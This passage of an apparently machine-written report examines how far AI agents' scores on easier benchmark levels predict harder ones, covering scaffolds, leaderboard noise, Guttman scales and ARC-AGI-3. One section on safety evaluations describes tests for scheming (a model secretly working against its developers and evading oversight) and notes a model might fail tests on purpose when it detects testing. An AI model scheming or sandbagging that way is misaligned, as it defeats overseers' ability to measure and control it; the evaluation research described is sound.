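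Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, the prediction held on level 1 but not on level 2.

Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, varied only the instructions in the prompt, from two lines to a strict six-stage procedure. Six models each attempted 24 small file tasks once under each version. Three of them responded quite differently:

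| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |

Cho concludes that the best amount of structure doesn't simply fall as models get stronger, but the evidence is uneven. Gemini failed one task with the light prompt and ten with the balanced one, and McNemar's test gives a $p$ of about 0.01 or less however those failures overlap. Qwen3.5-122B did best with the strict prompt, but only by one task over the light prompt and four over the balanced one, and either difference could easily be chance.

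Under the balanced and strict prompts, 25 of the 26 failures by Gemini and Qwen3.5-122B were answers in the wrong format. The models often added explanations where the program expected only structured data. Without the transcripts, an evaluator might have blamed these failures on poor reasoning.

Scaffolds don't always matter this much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models with three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. If about half the attempts succeed, 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a typical difference of about three percentage points. But on the earlier SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with one scaffold and 55.4% with another, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

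Small tests can exaggerate the effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score changed by up to four of 15 τ-bench tasks when the scaffold changed, but Claude Sonnet's score changed by two tasks when the same set-up was run again.

Adding tasks doesn't solve the problem if some models happen to suit some scaffolds better. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculate how reliably a benchmark can rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With unlimited tasks and $n$ scaffolds, the reliability of a benchmark's ranking can't exceed

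$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance from lasting differences between models, and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four. In the nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied most closely, even adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10.

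They also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models agree across two scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, though the second estimate is very uncertain (95% interval, 0.00 to 0.58). An evaluator who wants to diagnose a model rather than a complete agent should therefore measure the gap between levels with at least two scaffolds.

### What a leaderboard can resolve

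Even a benchmark with hundreds of tasks may be unable to separate similar agents. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) examined the September 2026 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*. The top ten agents were within 3.6 points of one another, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. The test could reliably detect differences of about 6.3 points or more. On a level with 50 similar tasks, that threshold would be about 20 points.

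Scoring errors add to the uncertainty. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, and the share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across the top 30 agents. After Dong and colleagues corrected the verdicts, the number of agents they couldn't distinguish from the leader fell from 23 to five. The correction also reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, but removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. Better tests can therefore identify a leading group without reliably ranking neighbouring agents.

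The same errors can distort the gap between two levels if they are more common on one than the other. Suppose an agent scores 60% on level 1 and 50% on level 2, but 5% of its level 1 passes and 18% of its level 2 passes are wrong. Its corrected scores are 57% and 41%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 16. Repeating the runs would not reveal the distortion, as with the do-nothing agent on τ-bench.

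Pass-or-fail scoring can also completely hide a difference between models. Dong and colleagues reran a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent has to speed up a program. Three models passed every time, but the median speed-up was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. For tasks like this, an evaluator can find the gap by recording the speed-up as well as whether the agent passed.

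## What success at an easier level says about a harder one

People often expect an agent that does well at one level to do fairly well at the next. Someone who has watched an agent read two calendars correctly nine times out of ten may trust it to write to Melissa and arrange the meeting. That inference rests on four premises:

1. The agent passed the easier level because it has the abilities that level requires, and not through luck, a memorised answer or a scoring error.
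2. The agent also has any further abilities that the harder level requires.
3. It can use all these abilities together, for as many steps as the harder level takes.
4. The scaffold, tools and budget at the harder level are no worse.

A score at the easier level is evidence only of the abilities that level requires. If the levels are nested, the harder one by definition requires at least one more ability, and an easier test can't show whether the agent has it. For example, an agent given only complete calendars has no reason to ask a question, so its score doesn't show whether it would ask when information is missing.

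If $R_1 \subset R_2$, an agent that passes level 2 without guessing must have every ability in $R_1$, so an agent that lacks one of those abilities can't pass level 2 without guessing. Both conclusions depend on the nesting. An agent can find a slot that suits Melissa and still write tactless messages, so success at the interactive version of the errand doesn't imply success at the version with a judge. Level 3 of Agent² RL-Bench can likewise drop the judge that level 2 requires, so success at level 3 needn't imply success at level 2.

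### Guttman's scale

The sociologist Louis Guttman described a way to check for this kind of order in the 1940s. On a Guttman scale, anyone who passes a harder item also passes every easier one. Three levels allow $2^3=8$ patterns of passes and failures, and only four of them fit:

| Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| fail | fail | fail |
| pass | fail | fail |
| pass | pass | fail |
| pass | pass | pass |

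If the three levels form a perfect scale, an agent that passes level 3 also passes levels 1 and 2, and an agent that fails level 1 also fails levels 2 and 3. But an agent that passes level 1 may pass all three levels, fail only level 3, or fail both levels 2 and 3.

Real results rarely fit the scale perfectly, so Guttman counted the exceptions. His coefficient of reproducibility is 1 minus the share of results that don't fit, and researchers usually ask for at least 0.90. If 20 agents attempt three levels, four misfits among the 60 results would give a coefficient of 0.93. The coefficient can mislead when nearly every agent passes level 1 and fails level 3, because few misfits are then possible.

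Whether a model's results fit a Guttman scale also depends on the pass mark. GPT-5.2 completed 91.7%, 72.2% and 80.0% of the tasks on PRISM's three levels. With a pass mark of 75%, it fails only the second level, which doesn't fit the scale, but with a pass mark of 70% it passes all three, which fits perfectly.

Even a perfect fit to a Guttman scale doesn't prove that the levels are nested. Tasks with 5, 20 and 50 steps of the same kind would probably fit one well, although the longer tasks only add more of the same work.

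### Bounds on doing two things at once

Suppose an agent reads the calendars correctly in 90% of meeting tasks and finds out Melissa's constraints in 60%. How often does it do both? If $a$ and $b$ are the two rates, the joint rate must satisfy

$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both})\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

which here gives 50% to 60%. Out of 100 tasks, the agent misreads a calendar in 10. If all 10 are among the 40 tasks in which it also fails to learn the constraints, it does both in 60 tasks. If all 10 are among the other 60, it does both in 50. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the answer is 54.

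If the task adds a requirement that nobody has tested, such as removing the provisional entry from Gerald's calendar, the joint rate could be anything from 0% to 60%, because the two known scores now set only an upper limit. If a test then showed that the agent meets the new requirement 80% of the time, the range would narrow to between 30% and 60%.

The range of possible success rates widens quickly with more requirements. An agent that meets each of ten requirements 90% of the time could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 90% of tasks that need all ten. If failures are independent, it would succeed on about 35%.

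These bounds assume that the agent does each part as well in the combined task as it does separately, which may be false. A long exchange with Melissa might push the calendars out of the text the model can see, and the joint rate could then fall below the lower bound.

### Negotiations that get harder by degrees

The inference should be safest when the harder level adds no new requirement. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with TERMS-Bench, in which an agent haggles over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. The simulator is a program with a hidden limit, and a language model only puts its decisions into words.

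The main score is the share of the available gain that the agent captures. If a buyer will pay up to $100 and the seller will accept as little as $60, there is $40 to divide. An agent that buys at $70 gains $30 and scores 0.75. An agent scores 0 if it fails to agree on a price when a deal was possible.

Zhang and colleagues calculate each negotiation's difficulty before it begins. When a deal is possible, difficulty rises if there is little to divide, if the agent is under more time pressure than the other side, and if the other side is aggressive. They sort the negotiations into five groups. All five require the same abilities, so they differ only in degree.

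The 13 models ranked in nearly the same order in each of the four easier groups as they did overall, but their order in the hardest group differed more. Spearman's rank correlation with the overall ranking, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.92 to 0.96 in the easier groups and only 0.62 in the hardest.

| Model | Overall rank | Rank in the hardest group | Score in the hardest group |
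|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 5 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2 | 9 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 1 | 0.51 |

A buyer of negotiation software who tested these models only on easy cases would have picked Opus 4.6 or GLM-5.1, which score 0.78 and 0.79 in the easiest group, but Gemini would have been a better choice for the hardest cases.

With 13 models, the 0.62 correlation has a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.9. Seven of the models are within 0.05 of one another overall, so they can easily swap places. The overall ranking also includes every group's results, which makes each correlation a little too high. But near-ties alone can't easily explain GLM-5.1's fall of seven places.

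Every model also scored lower on the hardest group than on the easiest, by 27% to 58%. So even where the ranking held, a model's score on easy negotiations was too high an estimate of how well it would do on hard ones.

TERMS-Bench also contains a truly nested pair of tests, because an agent has to reach a deal to get a good one. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, the models nearly always reached an agreement when one was possible. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro did so most often, in 99.9% of cases, but captured only 0.52 of the available gain. Opus 4.6 agreed in 99.3% of cases and captured 0.69. Once almost every model passes the easier test, its results no longer help predict results on the harder one.

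### When the ARC puzzles became interactive

The ARC-AGI benchmarks show what can happen when a new version adds requirements. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then applies it to a new grid. The tasks are static, and a program can check the answer by exact match.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with turn-based games in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent still has to model how something works, but must now explore to get its information. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation behind the benchmarks, lists exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition among the new abilities required.

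By then, frontier models were good at the static puzzles. Google had reported 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its release in February, and Anthropic had reported 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. On ARC-AGI-3, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and Grok 4.2 scored zero. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts human performance at 100%.

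Part of this drop comes from the scoring. ARC-AGI-2 counts correct answers, but ARC-AGI-3 also penalises wasted moves by squaring the agent's efficiency relative to a person's. If a person needs 10 moves to finish a level of the game, an agent that needs 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Gemini may therefore have finished more than 0.37% of the levels, even though it scored 0.37%.

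The drop also doesn't show which new requirement the models failed. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning in these games. If a model receives the screen as a grid of numbers and can't make out the objects in it, it may fail before exploration or planning comes into play. Paired variants could help settle this, for example the same game with and without a description of the objects on the screen.

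ARC-AGI-3 also may not keep every requirement of the static puzzles. The best system in a 2025 preview competition was StochasticGoose, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives its action efficiency as 12.58%, which isn't comparable with the launch scores because the preview used other games. But a system that learns by playing could do fairly well at such games without being able to solve a static puzzle, which would break the Guttman pattern.

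The gap then closed quickly. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard set-up.

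Astra's extra 30 points came from the scaffold. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted scaffold preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work. It therefore handles much of the memory, which was one of the new requirements.

The March and November scores also follow slightly different rules. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the human baseline for each level moved from the second-best player to the median player, and how an agent's maximum score on a level rose from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize calls the effect on scores marginal, so the changes can't explain a rise from under 1% to 70% or more.

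The ARC-AGI-2 scores in March were a very poor guide to how models would perform on interactive games. Language models were able to learn to play those games despite their ARC-AGI-3 scores.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

A similar unevenness appears in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. These are the main figures, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

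| Task | Period | Completed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August to mid-October | 25% |
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35% |

Doubling the length of the task lowers the success rate by 11 points, while the success rates for watching training runs and writing serving code differ by 54 points. Skill at watching training runs gives little reason to trust an agent with serving code, because an agent can spot a run that has gone wrong without being able to write fast, correct software. The reverse is also possible.

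If a project needed one task of each kind, the agent's chance of completing both unaided would be between 4% and 25% under the bounds.

Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so these results don't come from a controlled benchmark. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise since March (from 23% to 46% for the 2–4 hour tasks) may not be purely a gain in ability. The serving tasks may also have been longer than the monitoring tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as failing 75% of the serving tasks, but a task that needed help isn't necessarily a failure. In some of these, a person may have fixed one small thing and let the agent finish.

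### Why easy success is still evidence

A defender of the inference can reply that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI relies on this pattern when it combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reports that one general factor explains much of the variation between models. A second factor distinguishes models that are strong at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models tended to be.

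The results in this report partly support the reply. In InteractiveWorld, the eight models' static and interactive scores have a rank correlation of about 0.78. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues replaced the invented prices with real ones from Amazon listings, which made the range of possible deals much narrower relative to the range of prices. Across 11 models, the new ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with the old one.

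A strong correlation between scores at an easier and a harder level helps predict which model will do better at the harder level, but not how well it will do. The models in InteractiveWorld scored 24 points lower on average in the interactive form, even though their ranking stayed much the same. If every model lost 70 points, the correlation could still be perfect.

It also matters how many agents fail the harder level but pass the easier one. Suppose 40% of new agents can pass level 2, and all of those also pass level 1. If half of the remaining agents pass level 1 as well, then among the agents that pass level 1, the share that can pass level 2 is

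$$\frac{0.40}{0.40+0.50\times0.60}=\frac{0.40}{0.70}\approx57\%$$

A pass at level 1 raises the estimate from 40% to 57%, and a failure lowers it to zero. If level 1 is so easy that 95% of the remaining agents pass it, a pass raises the estimate only to 41%.

Correlations can also weaken when developers tailor an agent to one test, as STeP's developers did by writing procedures for WebArena's websites. A correlation measured on agents without such procedures would have overstated STeP's ability.

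Success at an easier level is stronger evidence of success at a harder one when the two levels are similar, many comparable agents have attempted both, and nobody has tuned the agent to the easier test. It is weaker evidence when the harder level adds a requirement that the easier one doesn't test. For example, maintainers in METR's study would have rejected many patches that passed SWE-bench's unit tests.

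### Using failure to rule out a dangerous ability

Some AI developers use failure at an easier level to rule out success at a harder one. Their safety frameworks require them to add safeguards when a model becomes dangerously capable, such as when it could help someone build a biological weapon. They can't test that directly, so they test abilities they think it requires. If the model fails, they conclude that it can't do the dangerous thing either.

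In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind tested for abilities a model would need for scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. To scheme successfully, a model would have to get around oversight and understand its own situation, so the researchers built five tests of the first ability and eleven of the second. They argue that a model that fails these tests almost certainly can't cause severe harm by scheming.

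This is a better argument than the one from easy success to hard success, because it follows from the nesting. The bounds put a number on it. If a task requires an ability that the model shows in only 2% of attempts, the model can't succeed at the task more than 2% of the time. But the argument holds only under certain conditions:

- **Every route to the harm requires the tested ability.** A model that can't design an experiment might still find a working protocol online. The tested ability also has to be easier in the sense of being part of the dangerous one, not merely easier for people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, point out that models reach expert level on many difficult tasks while failing others that most people find simple.
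- **The evaluators brought out the model's best performance.** Claude Opus 4.7 gained 28 points on GAIA's level 2 when Starace changed the scaffold. A model might also fail on purpose, if it can tell that it is being tested.
- **The scorer recognised good work.** In the audit of computer-use benchmarks described earlier, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong. When a test is supposed to rule out a danger, this is the worse kind of error.
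- **There were enough attempts.** If a model fails 60 times out of 60, its true success rate could still be about 5%. Someone who could try 100 times would then have a better than 99% chance of at least one success.
- **Nobody supplies what the model lacks.** A person with laboratory experience may need help with only one step, and the model may be good at that step.
- **The result is still current.** Fine-tuning or a better scaffold can add an ability after the test, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to at least 70% in eight months.

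As models improve and pass the easier tests, developers can no longer cite failure on those tests as evidence that the models lack a dangerous ability. Passing doesn't show that the models have the ability, either. Developers then have to run harder tests or act as if the models have it. Anthropic took the precautionary approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold for requiring them.

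### Matching each claim to its test

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has proposed levels that limit what anyone may claim from a result. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, set out six levels for agents that companies might buy. Each level tests certain principles for one specific task, such as booking flights, and permits one kind of claim:

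| Level | What the tests cover | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| R0 Research Grade | existing research benchmarks | The agent may be able to do the task. |
| R1 Capable | correct work in usual circumstances | It can do the task. |
| R2 Bounded | keeping to its assigned scope | It won't act outside its intended task. |
| R3 Confidential | protecting private data | It won't reveal confidential information. |
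| R3 Controlled | consent and involvement of the user | The user can control it. |
| R3 Robust | unusual cases, exceptions and uncertainty | It can handle more difficult situations. |
| R4 Secure | resisting attacks and misuse | Attackers can't compromise it or use it for harm. |
| R5 Reliable | predictability, explanations and similar qualities | It behaves consistently and helpfully. |

Under this scheme, a company whose agent reached R1 could say that the agent can book flights, but not that it keeps passengers' details private. If the agent also met the R2 and R3 Confidential requirements, the company could say both. MLCommons can test the three parts of R3 in parallel, so an agent may pass one and fail another.

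An agent can meet a higher level without meeting a lower one. An agent that does nothing never leaves its assigned scope and never reveals a secret, so it would meet the R2 and R3 Confidential requirements while failing R1. McGregor and colleagues avoid this problem by developing a benchmark for a level only once some agent has met the level below, because few people care whether an agent is discreet if it can't do the job. This order reflects what buyers need to know first and saves testing costs. They suggest a dependency between abilities only for R4, since agents that aren't bounded, confidential or robust are typically not secure either.

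The step from R0 to R1 guards against reading too much into a research benchmark. In one of the paper's fictional examples, three of the four agents do well on a research benchmark for managing a small shop's stock. One of them, InventoryAI, is a general model that its developer fine-tuned on that benchmark. At R1, only BodegaBot, whose developer trained it on extensive data from real shops, proves capable.

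Before treating failure on a research benchmark as proof of inability, an evaluator has to check that a good agent could have passed. Some of the original answer keys for τ-bench's airline tasks required the agent to break the airline's policy, so even a perfect agent would have failed those tasks. McGregor and colleagues say that research benchmarks can mislead only by making agents look too capable. They are right that an agent that solves the airline tasks may have exploited the benchmark, but they go too far in arguing that if no agent can solve them, we know that no agent can handle airline booking.

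When MLCommons published version 0.1 in December 2025, no agent had clearly done well enough to justify an R1 benchmark. McGregor and colleagues found that agents too rarely succeeded four times in a row at airline booking, shop orders and phone support. The closest candidate was Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. They compared the agents' profits with a $10,000 target, which they describe as arbitrary, and concluded that the results might justify moving to R1 but needed a closer look.
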